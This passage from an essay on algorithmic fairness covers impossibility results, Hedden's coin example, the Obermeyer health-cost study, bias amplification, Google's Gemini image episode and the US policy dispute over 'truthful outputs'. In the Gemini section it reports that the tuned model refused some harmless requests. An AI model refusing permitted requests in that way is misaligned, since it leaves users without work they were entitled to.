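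Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probabilities. Their first condition is calibration within groups. The other two are "balance" conditions, which are the equivalent of equal error rates. People who turn out to be positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out to be negative. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

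The tax example shows why. Let x be the average score of correct returns and y the average score of faulty ones. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of faulty returns, because 100 returns with a score of 0.3 must include 30 faulty ones. So

500x + 500y = 500 for the self-employed

800x + 200y = 200 for employees

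Dividing the first equation by 500 gives x + y = 1, and dividing the second by 200 gives 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the program makes no mistakes and gives every correct return a 0 and every faulty one a 1.

If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have other solutions, such as giving everyone the base rate as a score. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all the conditions can be approximately met only in cases close to one of the exceptions. These results hold however the scores are produced, even if a tax inspector works them out by hand.

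The theorem doesn't determine which condition to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that almost any set of risk scores will be open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias", but this doesn't settle whether all those criticisms are good ones.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden thinks most of them aren't. In his thought experiment, each person gets a coin at random and goes to one of two rooms at random. The coins are bent differently, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Suppose the coins then land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels.

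| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 of 20 | 6 + 4 = 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Right when it predicts heads | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Right when it predicts tails | 7/8 | 6/10 |

The predictor seems perfectly fair, since it ignores which room people are in and nobody could predict better from the same labels. Yet it violates ten of Hedden's eleven criteria, including equal selection rates, equal error rates and predictive parity, and satisfies only calibration within groups. The predictor does worse in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50, which makes them harder to predict. Unequal base rates can't explain the violations, since half the coins in each room land heads.

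One such case is enough to show that fairness doesn't require meeting a criterion, but Hedden accepts that violating the criterion may still be some evidence of unfairness. Similarly, a fever is a sign of infection even though not every fever is caused by one.

In *People are not coins* (2022), Viganò, Heitz and colleagues reply that a coin's label is about that coin, whereas most predictions about people come from data on other, similar people. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they say they dispute only the relevance of Hedden's argument to most machine learning. In their view, fairness may require a criterion for defendants that it doesn't require for coins.

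Two people whose coins are labeled 0.6 have the same chance of heads, but two defendants with the same COMPAS score may have very different chances of reoffending. One of them may be treated worse because of what people like him did, as students were when the A-level algorithm based their grades on their school's record. Hedden does extend his case to loans and crime by assigning real people to rooms at random, but he stipulates that each score is the person's true probability, which developers can rarely know. Still, beyond showing that people differ from coins, Viganò and colleagues need to explain why fairness to people would require equal error rates in particular.

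### Hellman's case for comparing errors

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what officials should believe about someone with a given score, while fairness is usually about what they do. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. Her belief is the same in both trials, but convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making him pay damages.

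The way a legal system balances its errors therefore reflects the weight it gives to each kind. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries applied that ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to Black defendants, they would be discriminating. Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In the tax example, it is 25/25 = 1 for the self-employed and 6.25/25 = 0.25 for employees, as if the office thought wrongly inspecting an employee was four times as bad as wrongly inspecting a self-employed person.

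But Hellman says this appearance can mislead. Blackstone's ratio is about cases with similar evidence, while a group's error rates cover everybody in it, including people whose cases are obvious. A group with more strong evidence against its members will have more flags, both right and wrong, even if the office uses the same standard for everyone. She concludes that unequal ratios aren't unfair in themselves but are a reason to look harder at the data.

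One thing to look for is whether the data measure what they are supposed to. Hellman cites a 1970s Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed to higher arrest rates for drunk driving among young men. Justice Brennan suspected that police arrested reckless young men and escorted reckless young women home. In the same way, if police are more likely to arrest Black reoffenders than white ones, the COMPAS base rates are partly a record of policing. That would undermine Northpointe's defence as well as ProPublica's charge, since a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and badly calibrated to crimes. (Hellman also worries about accurate data that reflect earlier injustice, which is a separate problem.)

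Hellman's distinction between belief and action is less convincing. Suppose 75% of flagged self-employed people had faulty returns but only 43% of flagged employees did. An office that inspected everyone with a flag would be inspecting employees on weaker evidence, and they could reasonably complain. Hellman would ask whether the inaccuracy helps or hurts them, just as she asks whether an exam that measures women's knowledge better than men's gives men lower or higher marks than they deserve. That is the right question, but it makes predictive parity relevant to action after all.

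### Long's case against

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. In one of his examples, a teacher marks the morning and afternoon sections of a course by the same standard and makes mistakes only on borderline essays. If the morning section has more borderline essays, more of its students will get the wrong grade. A morning student with an unfairly low grade can complain about the grade, but he has no reason to wish he were in the afternoon section, because his essay would have received the same mark there.

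The tax example supports Long in another way. Suppose 500 more self-employed people file simple returns, all of them correct, and the program flags none. The false positive rate for the self-employed falls from 125/500 = 25% to 125/1,000 = 12.5%, but the program treats nobody already in the group any better. If the 125 people it wrongly flagged were treated unfairly, it is hard to see how other people's simple returns could make their treatment half as unfair.

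Equalising the rates can also do harm. To lower the self-employed rate to 6.25% without a better program, the office could ignore a random three quarters of its flags on self-employed people. It would then catch about 19% of their faulty returns instead of 75%. Or it could raise the employees' rate to 25% by inspecting 150 more employees whose returns are correct, which helps no one. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) calls randomising a classifier's predictions in this way "intuitively disturbing" and treats calibration as clearly desirable. Hellman prefers to make the predictions more accurate for everyone, which avoids the problem but may not be possible.

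Long's argument depends on the essay getting the same mark in either section. If the teacher marked the morning essays while half asleep, a student would have good reason to prefer the afternoon. Error rates can't be used to tell these situations apart, because they measure only how many mistakes there were, not what caused them.

Whether people have a reason to prefer the other group also depends on how much they know. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) shows that statistical measures of fairness are generally disconnected from measures of people's welfare, but that under some conditions equal error rates are equivalent to "envy freeness", which usually means that nobody would rather have someone else's treatment. A taxpayer who knew only that her return was correct would rather be an employee, with a 6.25% risk of inspection, than self-employed, with a 25% risk.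 If she also knew what her return looked like, and that the program would treat it the same in either group, she would have no preference. Long's argument is about people who have this further knowledge, while much of the anger about COMPAS seems to come from people who don't.

Long and Hellman are closer than they first appear, because Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly and neither thinks a gap in error rates is unfair in itself. They differ over how much suspicion a gap should raise, which surely depends on the groups. Hellman puts most weight on gaps that affect people whom society has mistreated before, and few people would worry as much about a gap that affects the self-employed.

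### What calibration leaves out

Calibration withstands most of these objections, but it is a weak guarantee of fairness. Suppose the tax office stops reading returns and gives every self-employed person a score of 0.5 and every employee a score of 0.2. These scores are perfectly calibrated. If the office inspects everyone above 0.4, it will inspect all 500 self-employed people with correct returns and no employees. *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the announcement of two talks by the statistician Sharad Goel, says that calibration provides "little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

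The unfairness here comes from ignoring available information. Hedden considers a version of his experiment in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. The only calibrated predictor uses the room, and Hedden would rather accept using it than give up calibration. The tax office can't make the same argument, because it has the tax returns.

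Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, try to avoid the impossibility theorem by replacing calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning. As they explain in *Spanning in and Spacing out* (2024), Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores the group receives. Suppose the tax program gave a score of 0.8 to 75% of the faulty returns and 10% of the correct ones in each group, and 0.1 to the rest. The error rates would be equal, and both base rates would lie between 0.1 and 0.8. But a score of 0.8 would mean an 88% chance of a faulty return for the self-employed (375 out of 425) and a 65% chance for employees (150 out of 230). Spanning is compatible with equal error rates because it allows the same score to mean different things for different groups, and calibration was worth having because it prevents this.

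### From "skewed" to "unfair"

A gap between groups can support a charge of unfairness, but each kind of gap needs a different further premise.

| Finding | What must also be true for it to be unfair | A case where it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates differ | The groups don't differ in anything that ought to affect the decision, or each is owed an equal share regardless | More self-employed people file faulty returns |
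| Error rates differ | The system demands less evidence against one group, or has worse data on it that someone should have fixed | Room B has coins that are harder to call |
| The same score means different things | People act on the score at face value, and this harms the group | A doctor knows that a test reads high for one group and corrects for it |
| Changing only the group changes the output | The group ought not to matter to this decision | The questionnaire skips green cards for US citizens |

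People often leave these premises out. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) complain that researchers usually defend fairness measures by their mathematical properties and rarely explain the moral assumptions behind them. American employers and software developers often use the "four-fifths rule", which flags a possible problem if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that it isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination and is too crude to identify reliably which practices deserve a closer look.

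The gap also has to reflect more than chance. Suppose an employer hires half the applicants from a large group and three of the ten from a small one. The small group's hiring rate is only 60% of the large group's, but if each of those ten had a 50% chance of being hired, three or fewer would be hired about 17% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) replaces fixed cutoffs with statistical tests that adjust to the size of the group, though sometimes there are too few people to tell whether a gap is due to chance.

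The table's last row supports the most direct inference because the comparison holds everything else fixed, which is why a hiring test that changes only the name on a résumé is so persuasive. The inference also depends on the premise that an applicant's race shouldn't matter, which almost everyone already accepts.

Equal figures don't prove that a system is fair, either. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out. For example, a hiring model might give applicants over 55 extra credit for long experience and mark them down for any gap in employment, yet still accept them at the same rate as younger applicants. An older applicant with a short career and a gap would get the penalty without the extra credit.

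Whether a skew is unfair also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova notes that US federal courts designed one risk score to direct help towards high-risk people, not to punish them. In that case, a group with a high false positive rate gets more help than its members need. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should measure how automated decisions change people's welfare. For the tax office, that would mean counting the hours people lose as well as the number of flags.

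Much of what a chatbot or image generator produces, such as a picture of a nurse, has no error rate because there is no true answer to compare it with. Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, argue that finding a skewed pattern in a language model's output isn't enough to condemn it, and that the pattern is wrong when it amounts to wrongful discrimination. They rely on another of Hellman's ideas, that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning it treats them as having lower standing than others. On that view, someone who objects to 95 women in 100 pictures of nurses has to show that the pictures demean women or men in the society where they are seen. The objection could succeed even if 95 in 100 of the hospitals' nurses were women.

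## Is a model that reflects the world accurately unbiased?

If 88 of every 100 nurses are women, an image generator that puts women in 88 of every 100 pictures of nurses matches the real proportion. Some people would call its pictures unbiased for that reason. Others would say it has copied a bias, because more men would become nurses in a fairer society.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) gives the two definitions behind these reactions. The first is that bias is the "gap between the real world and the interpreted world", where the interpreted world is the picture a person or model has formed of the world. The second is that bias is the gap between that picture and an ideal world.

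### Two gaps

In their example, a model predicts that people from developing countries have had less education than people from developed ones, which is statistically true. The prediction is unbiased by the first definition because it matches reality, but biased by the second because it reflects a real inequality. Suppose adults average 12 years of schooling in a rich country and 8 in a poor one, and in an ideal world both would average 12.

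| Model's estimates (rich country, poor country) | Error for the poor country, against reality | Error for the poor country, against the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 8 | None | 4 years too low |
| 12 and 12 | 4 years too high | None |
| 12 and 6 | 2 years too low | 6 years too low |

For a factual question, the first definition is better. A charity deciding where to build schools needs the answer 8. An answer of 12 would mislead the charity and hide the inequality that people who prefer the second definition care about.

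Choi and colleagues use the first definition to study how models portray countries. Countries pursue their own interests, some more selfishly than others, and nobody has a moral duty to assume that they all behave alike. They say most machine-learning researchers use the second definition for people and expect a model to treat every group equally. They also cite studies in which models became less realistic as developers enforced equal treatment more strongly.

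The public also seems to put accuracy first. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. In both countries, accuracy and safety had the most support. People were more cautious about reducing bias and about using AI to promote a picture of a better society, especially in Germany.

The argument for the ideal standard is that a model that accurately reflects an injustice can help sustain it. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) gives the example of an image search that returns photos of men for a mostly male occupation. If a careers website used those photos, girls might be less likely to consider the job, and the next set of photos would show just as many men. Ferrara objects that defining bias as a departure from truth leaves out the harm errors cause and the social conditions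 behind them.

An ideal is harder to specify than a statistic, though. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) discusses a distinction between "statistical bias", where the data misdescribe the world, and "societal bias", where the world falls short of what it should be. It points out that identifying societal bias requires a moral theory, and that some of the differences that arise between people over their lives may be just. The ideal therefore need not be equality, and people who reject the real world as a standard may still disagree about what should replace it.

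*Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) suggests that the right standard depends on what the model is for. If a bank has been refusing loans unfairly, a program that predicts the bank's decisions should predict the unfair refusals too. But a program that advises the bank on whom to lend to should not repeat them, even if it learned from the same records.

### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

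A model can also be accurate about one thing and inaccurate about another. A score like COMPAS, for instance, can predict arrests accurately without predicting crimes accurately. A clear example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial program that selects patients for extra help, such as additional appointments and attention from specially trained nurses. The industry estimates that such programs score about 200 million Americans a year.

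The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. They compared the patients' scores with the later cost of their care and with how ill they were. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the extra help automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile for it.

The program treated the groups almost equally when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the year and white patients cost $4,995. But it did badly when judged by illness, because Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8.

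The program had learned to predict spending, and the health system spent on average $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, even though the program was never given patients' race.

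To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. Black patients' share of automatic selections rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new programs that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each program's scores.

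| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which still accounted for most of the spending that the cost program had captured. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the program predicted a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

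Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the extra help is partly meant to save money. But the program's stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, and it was inaccurate about those needs. Saying that it "accurately reflected an unjust society" therefore concedes too much to its defenders. The criticism doesn't depend on comparing the program's results to an ideal world, because how ill people are is a fact about the real one.

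Chronic conditions may not be a perfect measure either. The Black patients made fewer routine visits to doctors, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that used only 1,024 of the patients to work out which of the three outcomes would produce the least biased program. The method can help a developer choose between several outcomes, but only if someone has recorded them.

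### The proxy problem

Removing race from the health program's data did not stop its results from depending on race. Johnson calls this the proxy problem. Features that look harmless can correlate with membership of a social group and so act as proxies for it. Her example is Dr. R, who judged Mary by her test score alone.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to Dr. R's programme, all equally good at mathematics. Anyone who has taken a preparation course scores 80 and everyone else scores 70. Sixty of the men and thirty of the women have taken one, because men can get into the courses more easily. Dr. R admits everybody above 75, so 60 men and 30 women get in. Every score correctly records how the applicant did in the exam, but the scores are a poor guide to mathematical ability, which is the same for all 200 applicants. As in the health case, a better measure would solve the problem.

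But suppose the courses also teach mathematics that students need in their first year, so people who have taken them really do better. The scores are then accurate about what Dr. R wants to predict, and a more accurate test would not help the women. Johnson could still call the method biased, because women's unequal access to the courses explains the result. Someone who uses only the real-world standard would say that the unfairness lies in who got into the courses. That seems right about where the unfairness began, but Dr. R could still do something about it, for example by admitting people who haven't taken the courses and teaching them the material.

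Johnson thinks this sort of bias, where injustice has shaped the data, is probably the most persistent kind. An engineer could find a mistake such as a prejudiced rule or a careless survey, but here each step looks innocent to the engineer.

### Misinformed or biased?

The health program's defenders could also say that it relied on misleading evidence. A reviewer of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that misleading evidence doesn't make people biased. People once believed that the sun goes around the earth because their evidence supported it. They were wrong, but it would be odd to call them biased. The reviewer thinks Kelly has to call them biased because he treats truth as a norm, and systematically false beliefs depart from it. The reviewer holds instead that truth is the goal of belief, while the norm is to believe what the evidence supports.

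If that is right, a model that accurately fits skewed data may be inaccurate about the world without being biased. A statistician would still call its estimates biased, but not as a criticism of how the model was fitted to the data.

The argument works less well for models than for people, because somebody chose the model's data. Suppose a man grows up in a village with one newspaper and believes its slanted reports. He is misinformed. His cousin in the city subscribes to ten newspapers and cancels the nine that annoy him, so he is biased, even if everything he now believes fits what he reads. A model is like the villager because it has no choice about what it learns from, but its developers may be like the cousin, even if they meant no harm. Choosing the data that are easiest to get can skew a model as badly as choosing the data one likes.

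So the reviewer's point applies to the training procedure but not necessarily to the whole system, which includes the choice of data and of what to predict. In the health case, the manufacturer was able to test a better target using the same patients and inputs, so it was not limited to misleading evidence as people before Copernicus were. "Misinformed" would be fair if no better data had existed and nobody could have known what was wrong with the old data. It would stop being an excuse once a hospital learned about the problem and kept taking the scores at face value.

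### True generalisations about groups

Sometimes a statistic about a group is true and not misleading. Philosophers disagree about whether relying on it can still be a fault.

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, starts from a manual that teaches CIA analysts not to ignore base rates. She argues that people who live in a society structured by race but reject its racial categories must either go without facts about how groups differ or absorb those facts and work to control the associations that come with them. She draws what she calls "the sad conclusion" that as long as crime rates differ between racial groups, a perfectly rational person will behave differently towards members of those groups.

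Her best-known example, which Philosophie.ch's *Don't rush to judgment!* (2022) also describes, is about the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin gave a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he had been one of the first Black members. A woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat.

Suppose there were 20 Black men in the building that night and 19 of them were staff. The woman could say that her guess had a 95% chance of being right. But if 18 of the 19 staff wore uniforms, the only Black men without one were Franklin and one attendant, so the chance that a man dressed like Franklin was staff was 50%. People who defend a stereotype as good statistics have often ignored better evidence in front of them. This doesn't solve Gendler's problem, because sometimes there is no better evidence.

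Her critics argue that people can avoid the costs. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that people don't activate everything they have absorbed, and that they can arrange their surroundings so that biased associations stay inactive. Forgetting the stereotypes would be a worse solution because, as the philosopher Alex Madva points out in The Brains Blog's *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, someone who didn't know them couldn't recognise when other people were wronged by them.

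Developers face a similar choice about when a model should use information about race. A medical chatbot without that information might be slow to suggest sickle-cell disease, which is more common in people of African descent, but the same information could distort a model's advice about a job application. Suppressing an association doesn't tire a model as it does a person, but it can have other drawbacks. Karvonen and Marks, for example, measured a loss of general knowledge when they neutralised race and sex inside open models.

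Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* that a belief can wrong someone even if the statistics support it. Basu imagines a waiter, Spencer, who has read studies showing that Black diners tip less on average than white diners. He expects the Black diner at his table to tip badly and insists that facts can't be racist. In Basu's view, Spencer wrongs the diner just by believing the tip will be bad, whether or not he gives worse service.

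One problem with Spencer's belief is that he can infer less about one person from a group's average than he thinks. Suppose Black diners tip 13% on average and white diners 16%, and tips in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A randomly chosen Black diner would tip less than a randomly chosen white diner about 66% of the time. If Spencer always assumed that the Black diner would tip less, he would be wrong about a third of the time.

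Spencer could say only that the diner will *probably* tip less. In *Radical moral encroachment* (2019), Basu argues that how much evidence a belief requires can depend on what is morally at stake, so Spencer would need more evidence for this belief than for one about what the diner will order. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that beliefs themselves never wrong anyone. On that view, any wrong Spencer does must lie in something connected with the belief, such as how he formed it or how he acts on it.

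Developers don't have to settle this, because they can apply Basu's idea to what a model says instead of what it believes. Suppose that wrongly telling an employer that an applicant is unreliable does nine times as much harm as failing to mention it when it is true. If p is the probability that the applicant is unreliable, saying so does less expected harm than staying silent only if

9 × (1 − p) < 1 × p

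which means that p must be above 90%. A model whose probabilities were perfectly accurate would still be at fault if it called people unreliable at 66%.

Jessie Munton's *Beyond accuracy* (2019) identifies a different flaw, unrelated to morality. It argues that a statistic can be accurate without being "projectable", or legitimate to extend to cases people haven't observed. People who learn a statistic also form an idea, often without noticing, of the circumstances in which it holds, and that idea can be wrong even when the statistic is right. For example, figures on umbrella ownership in Bergen are no guide to ownership in Cairo. Similarly, Black patients at the hospital did cost less than equally ill white patients, but only given the care they were getting. Anyone who concluded that Black patients need less care would have extended a true figure too far. This explains well how a model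 can go wrong with correct data, since a table of costs doesn't include the reasons for them.

### Knowing what is possible

Munton also gives a reason based on knowledge, not fairness, for departing from accurate proportions. In *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge* (2021), the summary of a talk, she considers rules against gender stereotypes and efforts to represent minorities in children's books. She argues that people face a choice between knowing how things are and knowing how they could be. A child whose books match the real proportions of men and women in every job learns what is usual, but may not learn that a man can be a nurse.

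People usually see only a few pictures, so they may not see any male nurses, even if a single one would be enough to show that men can be nurses. If a generator matches the American workforce, in which women make up 87.8% of nurses, the chance that a child's first five pictures all show women is 0.878⁵, or about 52%. If it drew women 70% of the time, the chance would be about 17%, and at parity it would be about 3%. Munton's argument therefore supports showing more men than the workforce figure would, but it doesn't support parity in particular.

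The argument is weaker for users who want to know what nurses are actually like. An adult who has never visited the United States and sees equal numbers of men and women might reasonably infer that half of American nurses are men.

### When a model exaggerates a real difference

The generator that shows women in 95 of 100 pictures meets neither standard, because its share of women is above the American workforce figure and far above half. Exaggerating a real difference in this way is called bias amplification. The model in the schooling example did the same when it gave the poor country 6 years instead of 8. People who want accuracy can object to this, and so can people who want the pictures to be more equal than the world is.

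Training a program to be accurate about each case can cause amplification. Suppose a program has to write "he" or "she" in captions for 1,000 photos of American nurses, 87.8% of whom are women, and nothing in the photos shows the nurse's sex. If it always writes "she", it will be right about 878 times. If it writes "she" at random 87.8% of the time, its captions will match the workforce, but it will be right only about 786 times, because 0.878² + 0.122² = 0.786. Training that rewards each correct caption will therefore push the program towards always writing "she", which makes its individual guesses as accurate as possible but leaves men out of the captions entirely.

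The recent UN experiments by Choi and colleagues measured exaggeration, though of countries' voting records. GPT-4o-mini voted on 66 failed Security Council resolutions in the role of Russia, which had the least supportive record on most subjects by the researchers' measure. Its votes were 30 points more opposed than Russia's real ones, counting one point for each vote moved from "in favour" to "against". When it played France and the UK, its votes were 17 and 20 points more supportive than the real ones. The other three models stayed within 5 points of Russia's record, so an exaggeration that large isn't inevitable.

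Someone who wants the nurse pictures to match the workforce and someone who wants parity could both support reducing the number of women from 95 to 88. They would disagree about whether to go further.

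## Is correcting a model's output for fairness itself a bias?

Cutting the number of women from 95 to 88 would bring the nurse pictures closer to the American workforce, but cutting it to 50 would leave them further from it than before. A correction can therefore remove a skew or create one, depending on how far it goes and which standard it is measured against.

In early 2024, a correction Google had made went wrong. About three weeks after its chatbot, Gemini, became able to draw people, users noticed that it drew racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers. According to MobileSyrup, it also added people who weren't white to pictures of the American Founding Fathers. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". Google stopped Gemini from drawing people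 at all.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that the developers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may not want to see only one ethnicity when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog. But the developers had not accounted for requests where a range is clearly wrong. The model also became much more cautious than they intended and refused some harmless requests.

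A request for a picture of a dog walker leaves ethnicity open, so a dog walker of any ethnicity can be a good answer. A request for German soldiers in 1943 doesn't mention ethnicity either, but the country and the date largely settle it. A rule that varied ethnicity whenever the user didn't specify it would work for the dog walker and fail for the soldiers. The tuned pictures of soldiers were biased by a descriptive standard, since they repeatedly departed from the historical record in the same direction. It's much harder to say that the pictures of dog walkers were biased, because they have no such record to contradict.

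### Questions where a difference matters

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) trace the Gemini pictures to a wider habit of treating any distinction between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. One of those tests is based on the expectation that people be equally willing to date someone of any gender or age.

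Wang and colleagues wrote eight tests, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half the questions a difference between groups matters, and in the other half the right answer is to treat the groups alike. For example, a model that treated a hijab and a baseball cap alike would get US law wrong, because a clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear the cap but generally must accommodate the hijab.

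Four of the tests are descriptive, with questions about facts such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four are normative and depend on values that Wang and colleagues spell out, such as the view that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. (The descriptive and normative tests correspond roughly to the real-world and ideal-world definitions of bias.)

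They score each test in two ways:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

The first formula uses only the questions where a difference matters. A is the number of these the model gets right, B is the number where it picks the wrong group, and C is the number where it answers that there is no difference. D and E together are the number of other questions where the model picks one group when it should have treated both alike. A model that guesses scores about one third on both measures.

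Suppose a model gets 700 of the 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly picks a group in 150 of the other questions. Its difference awareness is 700/1,000 = 0.70 and its contextual awareness is 700/850 = 0.82. If an instruction to be fair makes the model more reluctant to pick any group, these counts might fall to 300 and 50. Contextual awareness would then rise to 300/350 = 0.86, while difference awareness would fall to 0.30. A developer who counted only wrongful distinctions would think the instruction had worked.

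In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on existing fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then added four published debiasing prompts to three of the larger models. In one, they instructed the model to "ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and in another they told it that the law forbids considering any protected characteristic. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The exception was a test about which religious groups had the better case for asylum in the United States. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts made models more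 willing to grant asylum to one group instead of denying it to both.

The scores fell most on the normative tests, where a fall is hardest to interpret. One question asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit management analysts from a particular racial group. A model that switches to "no additional effort" loses a mark if the group is underrepresented, but people who oppose affirmative action would say its answer had improved. The smaller falls on the descriptive tests are better evidence that the prompts caused bias, because those tests have factual answers, such as how many women work in an occupation, that don't depend on anyone's values.

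Even those falls don't show that every fairness correction makes a model less truthful. A model told not to consider sex is arguably following its instructions if it then doesn't say which sex is overrepresented. The prompts were too broad, like Gemini's tuning. But a better general instruction may be hard to find, because the researchers' prompts encouraging models to notice differences raised difference awareness and lowered contextual awareness.

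Developers can sometimes correct a bias without making the system assert anything false. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't indicate whether the doctor is a man or a woman, and Wang and colleagues describe a translation service that offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". Offering both corrects the assumption that doctors are men.

### The dispute over "truthful outputs"

Since at least December 2025, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), American officials have been arguing about whether fairness corrections deceive people. In the order, the administration argues that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, 90 days to explain when federal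 law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July, argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its system away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to make up for what the developer sees as "historical injustices". A company may avoid deceiving people by telling them that it puts other objectives first, but a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026).

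The statement was still a proposal at the end of August 2026. The FTC's two commissioners had voted to publish it for comment (FTC, 2026), and the comment period closed on 31 July. The FTC notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, gives no effective date. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) points out that such a statement isn't a rule and creates no new legal duties by itself.

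On the last day for comments, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) replied on behalf of the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia. They urged the FTC to drop the statement, arguing that it rests on the false assumption that AI models are neutral to begin with. They added that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law.

### What Colorado now requires

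Colorado has replaced the law that the executive order criticised. The original 2024 law would have required companies to avoid algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems for it, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

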